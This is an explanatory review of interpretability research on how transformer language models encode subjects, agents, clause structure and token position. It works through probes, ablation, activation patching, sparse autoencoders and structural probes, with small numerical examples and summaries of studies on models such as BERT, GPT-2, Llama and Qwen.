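# How Transformer Language Models Represent Grammatical Role, Clause Boundaries and Token Position

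## The residual stream, grammatical roles and token position: the basic concepts

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers, which each layer changes in turn. Training adjusts the network to improve its predictions, without explicitly teaching it grammar. Researchers have still recovered a good deal of grammatical information from the vectors of trained models, much of it from the middle layers, including whether a noun is the subject of its verb and where a clause begins and ends. They have also recovered each token's position in the text.

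Recovering such a fact does not show that the model uses it to predict the next token. It is also often unclear whether the recovered fact is about the grammatical subject, since the subject in ordinary English also tends to come first and to be the doer of the action.

### Subject, agent and topic

In English, a verb's grammatical subject is usually the noun phrase it agrees with. Agent and patient are semantic roles. The agent performs the action, and the patient undergoes it. The topic is what the sentence is about, which depends on context as well as form. In "The critic praises the writers", the critic is the subject and agent, and in most contexts also the topic. The passive gives the subject and agent roles to different noun phrases. In "The writers are praised by the critic", the plural "are" marks "the writers" as the subject, but the critic is still the agent.

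| Sentence | Subject | Agent | Likely topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic praises the writers. | critic | critic | critic |
| The writers are praised by the critic. | writers | critic | writers |
| As for the writers, the critic praises them. | critic | critic | writers |

Researchers usually take their labels from an existing annotation scheme. Universal Dependencies, a scheme that covers many languages, uses the label *nsubj* for nominal subjects of both active and passive verbs, with a recommended subtype for the passive. The label therefore marks the grammatical subject, whether or not it is the agent. But active clauses far outnumber passive ones in most text, so a classifier could score well on this label by picking out agents, or just the first noun.

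### Clauses and dependency trees

A clause consists of a verb and the words that depend on it. A relative clause modifies a noun. In "The critic that the writers admire praises the film", the relative clause "that the writers admire" modifies "critic". Its boundaries fall just before "that" and just after "admire".

A dependency tree records this structure as labelled links, each from a word, the head, to a word that depends on it. In "small dogs chase cats happily", the illustration that de Marneffe and Nivre (2019) use, "chase" is the head of its subject "dogs" and of its object "cats". The sentence about the critic has a deeper tree:

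```
praises
├── critic (subject)
│   ├── the
│   └── admire (relative clause)
│       ├── that (object)
│       └── writers (subject)
│           └── the
└── film (object)
    └── the
```

The nearest noun before "praises" is the plural "writers", but the verb agrees with "critic", five words back. A model that gives "praises" a higher probability than "praise" is therefore not relying on the nearest noun. It may still be relying on the first noun in the sentence, which also gives the right answer here. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in a single grammatical point, such as this verb ending. Researchers test a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them, and a structural probe estimates this distance from the words' vectors.

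### Layers and the residual stream

The model first looks up each input token in a table that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. These vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A standard layer then processes them with an attention block and an MLP block.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position t, a head computes a query vector q(t), and for every token s it computes a key vector k(s) and a value vector v(s). The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head sums the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the vector of token t.

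In a model that predicts the next token, a causal mask restricts the sum to positions up to and including t. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the resulting weights as a lower triangular matrix, with only zeros above the diagonal. When such a model processes "The writers are praised by the critic", its vector for "writers" therefore cannot depend on "praised" at any layer. That vector can encode a guess that the noun will be a subject, but only the vectors of later tokens can encode that the writers are the ones being praised. Much of the older research is based on BERT, a 2018 Google model that has no causal mask and was trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides.

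The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a small network that acts on each token's vector separately. It can transform what is already in the vector but cannot add information from other tokens.

Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update to what was there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified and without the rescaling step known as layer normalisation, the stream after layer ℓ is

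h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)],

where h(0) is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the blocks. Whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer, unless some later layer adds its negative and cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP units do this kind of clearing.

The contents of the stream change with depth. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector at the first layer encodes little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a single fixed matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token. Studies differ on which layers in between count as the middle layers, and a layer number means little without the depth of the model, because layer 10 is near the end of a 12-layer model but near the start of a 48-layer one.

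### How a model receives word order

Apart from the mask, attention does not depend on token order, so shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the weighted sum that a first-layer head computes. Most models therefore use a positional encoding to supply the order. GPT-2 (2019) adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer. Most recent open models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles that grow with position and adds nothing to the stream. The encoding therefore affects a score only through the distance between the two tokens. Some experimental models have no positional encoding, so the mask is their only source of order, but they still come to carry information about absolute position.

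A positional encoding is part of a model's design, whereas a position code is any internal representation of a token's position that researchers find in the trained model. That position may be relative to the start of the text, paragraph, sentence or line, or it may be based on order of mention.

### Directions in the stream

A vector of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which points can differ. A direction carries a property if one can predict the property from how far along the line a vector h lies. This distance is the dot product w·h, where w has length one and points along the line. We have no reason to expect any one of the d numbers to carry a property by itself because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the entire stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the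 model's behavior.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list representations it fails to describe. Some properties need a subspace spanned by several independent directions. Representing a whole sentence as a plain sum of word vectors also loses the words' roles, because the sum of "critic", "praise" and "writers" is the same whether the critic praises the writers or the writers praise the critic. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models bind each word to its role by taking the outer product f ⊗ r of a word vector f and a role vector r, and then add up these products. Swapping the two nouns then changes the total.

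A two-dimensional example shows how a probe uses a single direction. Suppose that in "The critic praises the writers" the vector of "critic" is h = (2, 1) and that of "writers" is g = (0.2, −1.4). A probe for subjects has the weight vector w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and the offset b = −0.5. Its output for "critic" is σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here w·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe classes the noun as a subject. For "writers", w·g = 0.12 − 1.12 = −1, and σ(−1.5) is about 0.18, so the probe does not class it as a subject. With a causal mask, the vector of "critic" contains no information about the verb, so the probe can only predict that noun's role from the words so far.

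Ablation of the direction subtracts from each vector its component along w:

h' = h − (w·h)w = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

| Vector | Coordinates | Dot product with w | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "critic" | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.82 |
| "writers" | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | 0.18 |
| either one after ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.38 |

The two nouns differed only along w, so they are now identical and no classifier could tell them apart. Real vectors rarely differ along only one direction. If "writers" is at (−1.4, −0.2) instead, its dot product with w is still −1 and the probe's output is still 0.18, but ablation moves it to (−0.8, 0.6), while "critic" is at (0.8, −0.6). The old probe now gives both nouns the same output, but a new probe that points along (0.8, −0.6) separates them perfectly.

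*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by repeating the procedure until no linear classifier succeeds. Each round trains a new classifier on what is left and removes its direction. Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to remove words' association with men or women from static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. So even a thorough linear ablation can leave the property in the vectors, in a form that a later MLP block might be able to use.

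### Probes, ablation, patching and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a classifier like the one in the example, with w and b fitted to labelled vectors from a model whose own weights stay fixed. Good accuracy on new sentences shows that the vectors contain information about the property and that a linear classifier can extract it. It is less obvious how high the accuracy must be to count as good. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the comparisons that researchers have tried, including a control task in which they assign labels at random and test how well the probe can memorise them. A probe for subjects might also rely on word identity, since "he" is nearly always a subject and "him" nearly never is. A deeper limit is that the probe doesn't interact with the model after the vectors have been collected. Belinkov stresses that a probe reveals a correlation between vectors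 and a property, and leaves open whether the model uses the property to make its predictions.

In an ablation, the researcher removes something during processing and observes the output. The target can be a direction, as above, a whole component such as an attention head, or the link through which one token attends to another. If the predictions change, the model was using something the ablation removed, but the ablation may have removed more than the property the researcher had in mind. Setting a value to zero can also bias the result. In the example, it leaves the probe's output at 0.38, on the "object" side, whereas setting the dot product to 0.5, the average of the two nouns, would give an output of exactly 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this second method, called mean ablation, slightly more principled for this reason. An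 ablation without effect is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Sometimes a backup head compensates for the missing one, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of what was lost.

Activation patching replaces a vector with the corresponding one from another input, which keeps the model closer to its normal range of operation. Zhang and McCoy used texts in which an active sentence, "the linguist will see the student", precedes an unfinished passive, "the student will be seen by the". The model should continue with "linguist". In a second text, "actor" replaces "linguist". They ran the first text and saved its vectors, then ran the second, overwrote one vector at one layer with its saved counterpart, and measured how far the prediction moved from "actor" towards "linguist". They repeated this for every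 token at every layer of OLMo-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Patching was effective at the subject noun in the early layers and at the final token in the late layers.

Patching traces only the difference between the two texts. Here, a different noun fills the same subject role in each, so the experiment locates the word the model depends on but does not isolate a representation of subjecthood. Swapping the two nouns of the active sentence would change their roles, but it would change their order too. The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a vector from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the original vector was necessary.

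A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network used to find directions without labels. It encodes a vector h as a list z of activations of units called latents, then reconstructs h as a sum of the latents' directions, each multiplied by its activation. There are usually several times as many latents as h has dimensions. In the standard form, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the activations, which makes most activations zero for any given token. A researcher then reads the texts that activate a latent and names it, and grammatical categories enter only at this stage. One known fault is absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some tokens because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a latent for subjects might not activate on "he" because a latent specific to that word does.

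Zhang and McCoy compared SAE latents with known pairs of word and role, such as "actor" as subject, in six models. For each pair they measured how often the matching latent was more active on a sentence that contained the pair than on one that did not. For latents trained without labels, the averages ranged from 73% to 98%, where chance is 50%. But all the sentences had the form "the … will … the …", so the subject was always the agent and the first noun, and the latents could have been responding to any of these three properties. As with a probe, a match between a latent and a grammatical category is only a correlation unless changing the latent's activation also changes the model's output.

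## Classifiers that tell subjects from objects

The simplest way to look for grammatical role in a language model is to train a probe to classify a noun as a subject or an object from that noun's vector alone. *Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues, 2021) did this with multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google trained on text in many languages. The probes were accurate, and later studies borrowed much of the method. It has been harder to determine whether such probes detect grammatical role or something that usually accompanies it.

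### Training in one language and testing in another

For each of 24 languages, Papadimitriou and colleagues collected 1,012 subjects and 1,012 objects of transitive verbs. The nouns came from treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated with Universal Dependencies trees. The researchers left out pronouns and the subjects of passive verbs. They ran each whole sentence through mBERT but gave the probe only the noun's vector from one layer. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, so unlike a linear probe, it could draw a curved boundary between the two classes. They trained 312 probes, one for each pairing of a language with one of 13 sets of vectors (the input to the first layer and the outputs of all 12 layers).

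Accuracy was highest in layers 7 to 10 of 12, where it exceeded 90% for most languages. When the researchers tested each probe on the other languages without retraining it, accuracy at layer 10 averaged 82.61% over all pairs of languages. English marks objects by word order and Finnish largely by case endings, so a probe that had learned only one language's way of marking them should do badly in the other. mBERT must therefore encode something about these nouns in a similar way across languages, but this need not be grammatical role. Subjects are more often people or animals than objects are, so a probe that only distinguished animate from inanimate nouns would also transfer to some extent.

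*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) describes a parallel result in two newer models, Llama 3 and Aya-23. It reports that for most of the grammatical concepts it covers, several SAE latents matter in nearly all the languages that express the concept. One of these concepts is accusative case, which marks direct objects in many languages.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested their probes on the subjects of verbs without an object, as in "The lawyer laughed". English treats such a noun like any other subject ("she laughed", "she saw her"). Basque is an ergative language, meaning it gives this noun the same case as an object. The probes were trained only on transitive clauses, which do not reveal which system a language follows. Yet probes trained on Basque, or on the partly ergative Hindi and Urdu, were more likely than the others to class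 these nouns as objects, even when tested on other languages. The vectors of nouns in transitive clauses thus seem to reflect how the language groups its roles elsewhere. The evidence is thin, since it rests on three languages. Even the Basque probe did not treat these nouns fully as objects, and the probes for Finnish and Estonian, which are not ergative, showed the same tendency.

### Graded subjecthood

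The probes' output also varied among nouns with the same grammatical role. At layer 10, the probes separated active subjects from objects but did not clearly assign passive subjects, such as "lawyer" in "The lawyer was chased by a cat", to either class. Within a role, animacy raised the probability of the "subject" class by 16%, and nominative or ergative case, which typically marks agents, raised it by 15%.

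Papadimitriou and colleagues relate this to a view in linguistics that subjecthood comes in degrees. On this view, the best subjects are both agents and topics, like "he" in "He kicked the ball". In "The lake, which Jack Frost visited, froze", the lake is the subject but is not an agent and not clearly the topic.

But a probe can give graded outputs even if the model has no graded category. Suppose a noun's vector has one direction for whether the noun is a subject, with a value s of +1 or −1, and another for whether it is an agent, with a value g of +1 or −1. In active transitive clauses, the two values nearly always agree. A probe trained on such clauses can therefore predict the labels about equally well from either direction, and it will probably use both. Let its output be σ(2s + 2g), with σ as in the earlier example.

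| Noun | s | g | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of an active verb | +1 | +1 | 0.98 |
| Object of an active verb | −1 | −1 | 0.02 |
| Subject of a passive verb | +1 | −1 | 0.50 |

The passive subject lands exactly in the middle, although neither property comes in degrees. A third direction for animacy would spread the outputs further.

The passive result shows that these probes had not isolated the grammatical subject, but mBERT may still have an abstract subject category, because some other direction might put active and passive subjects on the same side. A researcher could look for that direction by training a probe with passive subjects labelled as subjects, then testing it on constructions absent from its training set. The 2021 study excluded passive subjects from training to avoid confusing subjecthood with agency, but the two coincide in active clauses, so training on those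 alone cannot separate them.

Role and meaning may also be hard to separate because the model adjusts its representation of a noun's meaning to the noun's role. Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, trained a mapping from BERT's word vectors to features of meaning collected from human participants, then applied it to nouns in particular sentences. The same word scored as more agentive as a subject than as an object. A probe that detects agent-like meaning will therefore often identify the subject correctly even when the noun refers to an inanimate thing.

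### Nouns in untypical roles

In "The chef chopped the onion", a reader can identify the subject from the words alone. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, cite experiments in English and Russian in which people could usually guess which noun was the subject without seeing the word order. A classifier's high accuracy on ordinary text may therefore reflect vocabulary. They tested cases where vocabulary gives the wrong answer, and chose English because its word order determines grammatical role directly.

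The models were the 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer, again a perceptron with 64 hidden units, this time on 864 subjects and 864 objects. Another probe received only the static word vectors, which contain no information about position or context. If this probe gave a noun a probability above 0.5 of being a subject, the researchers counted it as a typical subject, and otherwise as a typical object. They could then separate nouns in their typical role from nouns in the opposite one. A short version of the study, *When classifying arguments, BERT doesn't care about word order*, contrasts "The man held the umbrella" with "The umbrella protected the man".

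For nouns in their typical role, accuracy was high at every layer, starting from layer 0 (the input to the first layer). For nouns in an untypical role, the classifier's output at low layers reflected the word's typical role rather than its role in the sentence. The output moved towards the actual role over layers 1 to 6, the first half of the network, and became accurate only after that. This roughly matches the peak at layers 7 to 10 in mBERT. The low starting accuracy is not very informative, because the researchers had defined an untypical role as one that the static probe gets wrong. The later rise is the main finding, and it must come from context. An average over all nouns would obscure this rise, since most nouns in ordinary text are in their typical role.

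To test whether the probes relied on word order or only on which other words were present, the researchers swapped the subject and object in sentences from the treebank, producing pairs like "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef". They swapped only nouns of the same number, so verb agreement gave no clue. The automatic procedure produced some odd sentences, such as "A hand raises her girl". In the higher layers, the probes from the first experiment classified both versions with high accuracy. The two versions contain the same words, so the difference in classification must come from their order.

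Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether word order matters only because subjects tend to come early. They trained and tested new probes on sentences with scrambled words, in which no word had moved more than two places. Each noun was still roughly as early or late as before, but accuracy on untypical nouns fell close to chance, so rough position is not enough. The test was imprecise, though, because scrambling could also move a noun past its verb. For example, "The chef chopped the onion" could become "The chopped onion chef the", which also reverses the order of the two nouns.

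The probes may simply detect whether a noun comes before or after its verb, and the experiments do not rule this out. In English clauses with a subject and an object, the subject almost always comes before the verb and the object after it, even after the nouns are swapped. In GPT-2, the causal mask keeps information about the verb out of the first noun's representation, so the probe can at most detect a prediction that a noun with no verb before it will be a subject.

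Another study gives some reason to doubt that GPT-2 makes much use of this information. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, measured surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns a word a lower probability. Across their models, swapping the two nouns affected surprisal less than replacing one of them, and in the small version of GPT-2 swapping had no effect. Their sentences differed from those in the probe studies, so the results do not directly conflict. A direct test would change the role information in the vectors and measure the effect on the predictions, as researchers have done for the subject's grammatical number.

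### Similarity between whole sentences

A probe can identify role accurately even if role has little weight in the model's overall representation of a sentence. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured that weight in four models trained only to predict words: BERT, the small GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters, 32 layers) and Persimmon (8 billion parameters, 36 layers). They wrote 94 sentences, each with two people who could equally well have swapped roles, and compared each sentence with several variants.

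| Sentence | Subject | Agent | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author. | lawyer | lawyer | active |
| The author saved the lawyer. | author | author | active |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | author | lawyer | passive |

Both variants have "author" as their subject and first noun, so if a model represented only the subject, neither would be closer to the original. If it also gave a large weight to who did what to whom, the passive should be closer. The researchers took one vector per sentence, from the final period or, in BERT, from a special token at the start of the input. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product after scaling both to length one. In all four models, the swapped active sentence was closer to the original than the passive was. When 117 people rated such pairs for similarity, they favoured the passive.

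The comparison favors the swapped sentence because it has exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". But people saw those extra words too and still relied on the roles.

Since role information might be in only a few units, the researchers also trained linear classifiers, which could use any helpful combination of units. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 constructions that ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each classifier received the difference between two sentences' vectors and predicted whether the giver and receiver were the same in both. The researchers trained the classifiers on ten constructions and tested them on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible splits.

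Most accuracies were below 0.6, where chance is 0.5. The best result came from layer 5 of 12 in GPT-2, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.667. Accuracy at that layer ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions were held out, so the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the constructions in its training set. Denning and colleagues compared this with a human figure of 0.703, the share of participants who rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with opposite roles. This share is not strictly comparable with a classifier's accuracy on single pairs.

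Attention heads gave a clearer result. The researchers tested only BERT, because their method needed attention in both directions. For each head, they recorded ten attention weights between the verb and the nouns and trained the same kind of classifier on them. Head 5 in layer 11 of 12 reached 0.79, and this hardly changed with the number of grammatical differences between the two sentences. In most constructions, the verb in this head attended more to the agent than to the patient, regardless of which was the subject.

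### Why a noun can carry a clear signal and a sentence a weak one

The attention result helps reconcile the weak sentence classifiers with the accurate noun probes. A head computes its weights from the vectors of the words, so if the weights distinguish agents from patients, those vectors must contain that information in some form. The noun probes use vectors of this kind, whereas Denning and colleagues mainly used the vector of the period or of BERT's special token. They report similar results for the average over all token vectors and for the verb's vector in BERT, but did not test the nouns separately.

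Cosine similarity also treats all directions alike. Suppose sentence vectors have 768 units, each scaled to a variance of one, so that the squared length L² is about 768. Two vectors of equal length at distance D have a cosine of 1 − D²/(2L²). If swapping agent and patient moves the vector from +2 to −2 along a single direction, D² is 16 and the cosine is about 0.99. If changing active to passive shifts 100 units by 1 each, D² is 100 and the cosine is about 0.93. The swapped sentence is then much closer to the original than the passive is, although a probe on that single direction would tell the swapped sentence from the original every time.

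This does not explain the weak classifiers, which were free to use a single direction if there was one. But they had a harder task than the noun probes. A noun probe has to decide only whether the noun in front of it is a subject. A sentence vector covers all the participants at once, and there may be no direction in it that means "same agent" for every pair of nouns. If the model binds words to roles by outer products, as Zhang and McCoy propose, then exchanging "doctor" and "nurse" changes the vector by

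(d − n) ⊗ (a − p),

where d and n are the word vectors and a and p the vectors for agent and patient. For another pair of nouns, the first factor is different. A classifier trained on doctors and nurses will help with drivers and passengers only if the difference between the two words is similar in both pairs. Each noun's role may still be easy to recover. Zhang and McCoy's own probes identified the subject, verb and object from a single sentence vector almost perfectly in most cases, though only in active sentences with one fixed word order.

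### Newer models

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on current models. It applied linear probes to vectors from about three quarters of the way through Qwen3.6-27B (layer 48 of 64) and two Gemma 3 models, with 12 billion parameters (layer 36 of 48) and 27 billion (layer 46 of 62). Its 2,400 sentences used three pairs of nouns (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger). Each noun was agent as often as patient and came first as often as second, in constructions that included passives and relative clauses. Word order alone therefore could not distinguish agent from patient, whereas it could distinguish subject from object in the studies of those roles.

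| Where the probe reads | Nouns in the test | Accuracy in the three models |
|---|---|---|
| End of the sentence | same pairs as in training | 0.975 to 0.989 |
| End of the sentence | a new pair | 0.283 |
| The noun itself | a new pair | 0.594 to 0.644 |

At the end of the sentence, the probe detected almost perfectly whether the doctor was the agent if it had been trained on sentences about doctors and nurses. With a new pair of nouns, it did worse than chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probing set-up. One likely difficulty is that the label concerns one of the two nouns, and nothing at the end of the sentence indicates which. The outer-product account would also predict poor transfer, but not a result below chance.

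The probe transferred only weakly at the noun itself. The causal mask accounts for part of this. At the first noun, the model has not yet seen whether the verb is active or passive, so no probe can beat 50% on first nouns whose role depends on that. Even with perfect accuracy on second nouns, a probe would reach only 75% over the active and passive sentences. The probe may also have overfitted to the nouns in its training set. In Qwen, a probe restricted to a random 16-dimensional subspace transferred better than one that used the whole vector (0.713 against 0.594). The models themselves did much better. When asked questions such as "Who treated someone?", Qwen gave the right role in 79.0% of cases, the smaller Gemma in 88.3% and the larger Gemma in 99.0%. So the models can identify the agent, even though a linear probe on the noun finds only a weak general code for that role.

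Much smaller models also learn something about agents and patients from predicting text. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four models from scratch, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters, not counting the word vectors. They tested how well linear probes could find the answer in a sentence to questions such as "Who took a walk?", and scored the overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100 (the F1 score). The probes scored 36.4 to 44.7 with trained layers and 24.2 to 26.1 with untrained ones. Both ranges include some adaptation to the task, because the researchers let the word vectors change while the probe trained.

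They also found neurons in the MLP blocks that were selective for agents. They disabled these neurons, trained the model on the questions and measured its score on agents. The score fell by 2.9 points in the smallest model but rose by 14.4 in the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, but in repeated runs on GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of small models, removing such neurons also did less harm in larger models. In the larger models, then, a neuron's selectivity for agents did not show whether the model needed that neuron to identify them.

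## Probes that read syntax trees and clause structure

A probe that reads a single noun's vector can classify the noun as a subject, but it cannot identify which verb the noun is the subject of. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a probe that instead compares two words' vectors to estimate how many links separate the words in the dependency tree. These estimates are enough to rebuild the tree. The probe does worst on links between clauses, so researchers have also tested more directly whether a word's vector carries information about its clause.

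### The structural probe

In "The dogs that the cat chased slept", the subject of "slept" is "dogs", although "chased" and "cat" are both closer to the verb. Distance in words and distance in the tree therefore disagree:

| Pair | Words apart | Links apart |
|---|---|---|
| dogs, slept | 5 | 1 |
| dogs, chased | 4 | 1 |
| cat, chased | 1 | 1 |
| chased, slept | 1 | 2 |
| dogs, cat | 3 | 2 |
| cat, slept | 2 | 3 |

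The probe consists of a matrix B, which maps each word's vector h to a vector Bh with fewer dimensions. Its estimate of the tree distance between words i and j is the squared distance between their mapped vectors:

D(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀBᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ).

Training uses sentences with annotated trees. If T(i, j) is the true number of links between two words and n is the length of the sentence, training looks for the B that minimises

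(1/n²) Σ |T(i, j) − D(i, j)|,

summed over all pairs of words in each sentence and then over all sentences. The factor 1/n² keeps long sentences from dominating.

For a new sentence, the researcher computes D for every pair of words and takes the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of n − 1 links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm finds it by starting from one word and repeatedly adding the shortest link to a word not yet in the tree. If the distances were exact, this would be the correct tree, because linked words are at distance 1 and all other pairs are farther apart. The usual score is the share of true links that appear in the recovered tree, ignoring their direction and type.

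Squaring the distances makes an exact fit possible. If "slept" is at (0, 0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0, 0), "chased" at (1, 1, 0) and "cat" at (1, 1, 1), each link runs along its own axis. The squared distance from "cat" to "slept" is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the other pairs in the table also match. Unsquared distances could not reproduce this tree. "Dogs" has links to "the", "chased" and "slept", and any two of these are two links apart, so "dogs" would have to lie halfway between each pair, which is impossible for three different points.

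Hewitt and Manning found suitable maps for BERT and for ELMo, an older, non-transformer model, but not for their baselines. On the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated English, their probe recovered 79.8% of links from layer 7 of the 12-layer BERT and 82.5% from layer 15 of the 24-layer version, according to the website Oliver's Notes.

These percentages depend on the probe as well as the model. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the matrix B but trained it only to make the correct tree the shortest one, without requiring accurate distances between remote words. On the final layer of multilingual BERT, this version recovered more links in seven of nine languages, and 11.1 percentage points more in English. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, used the same model and a similar set-up but replaced the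 distance with

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²).

This raised the share of recovered links in all six languages White and colleagues tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English. They conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. But their formula levels off at 2, which also lets the probe ignore distant word pairs. In English, a change with that same effect improved Hall Maudslay and colleagues' linear probe by more than twice as much, so White and colleagues' gain is weak evidence for non-linear encoding.

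### Reading subjects and objects from angles

Distances in a syntax tree do not distinguish a subject from an object. In "The cat chases the mouse", both nouns are one link from the verb, and swapping them leaves every distance the same. Hewitt and Manning also trained a probe to estimate each word's depth in the tree. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent, so depth gives each link a direction, but it does not distinguish the subject from the object here because both nouns are equally deep.

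Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, used the direction of the difference B(hᵢ − hⱼ) as well as its length. Their Polar Probe trains a single matrix B with two goals. The first is to match tree distances, as in the structural probe. The second, weighted ten times as heavily, takes pairs of links from the training sentences and pushes the cosine of the angle between their difference vectors towards 1 if the links are of the same type, such as two subject links, and towards 0 otherwise. After training, the researchers sum the differences for each type of link to get a typical direction for that type. They assign a new link the type whose direction it matches best, ignoring sign, and then use the sign to determine which of the two words is the head.

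In a hypothetical two-dimensional version, the subject direction is (1, 0) and the object direction is (0, 1). "Chases" is at the origin, "cat" is at (0.9, 0.3), and "mouse" is at (0.2, 1.0).

| Noun | Squared distance from "chases" | Cosine with subject direction | Cosine with object direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| mouse | 1.04 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Both squared distances are close to 1, so a structural probe would link both nouns to the verb without showing their grammatical roles. The angles show that "cat" is the subject. Subtracting in the other order changes 0.95 to −0.95, so the sign distinguishes the head from the dependent.

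The two goals are not fully compatible. In "small brown dogs", both adjectives have the same relation to "dogs". If every link had length one and all links of a type had the same direction, the adjectives would be at the same point, and the distance between them would be 0 instead of 2, their distance in the syntax tree. In practice this does little harm, since the Polar Probe recovered about as many links as the structural probe.

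Diego-Simón and colleagues tested their probe on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, using annotated English web text. The probe did best at layer 16 in all three models, which is two thirds of the way through BERT-large (24 layers) but halfway through the other two (32 layers). At that layer, it correctly identified the link, its type and its direction for 70.2% of words in BERT-large, 60.6% in Mistral and 62.9% in Llama. In Llama, the probe worked best with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the model's vectors have.

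They also measured how often two links of the same type had more similar directions than two links of different types. The figure was 95% for the Polar Probe, 74% for the structural probe and 50%, or chance, for a Polar Probe trained on a model with random weights. But it was 80% for the model's vectors without a probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that words of the same part of speech cluster together, which reveals many relations, such as the one between an article and its noun. Part of speech doesn't distinguish subjects from objects, since both are nouns linked to verbs, so the probe may use word order to tell them apart in English. The probe identified relations reliably in both clauses of test sentences with relative clauses, such as "The book that the boy reads fascinates my teacher", but each subject still comes before its verb. So, as with the noun probes, it remains unclear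 whether the "subject" direction marks grammatical subjects.

### How word distance misleads the probes

A score averaged over ordinary text can hide systematic errors, because most links in such text join neighbouring words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) re-examined both probes at layer 16 of the same three models, using web text and 80,000 generated sentences that varied one property at a time.

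Word distance and depth in the tree lowered the probes' accuracy the most. To vary distance alone, the researchers put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where no other noun could be mistaken for the subject. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Polar Probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe. In web text, links ten levels down the tree were hardly easier to recover with a probe than from the raw vectors. How predictable the words were made little difference, so the probes are not simply detecting familiar word combinations.

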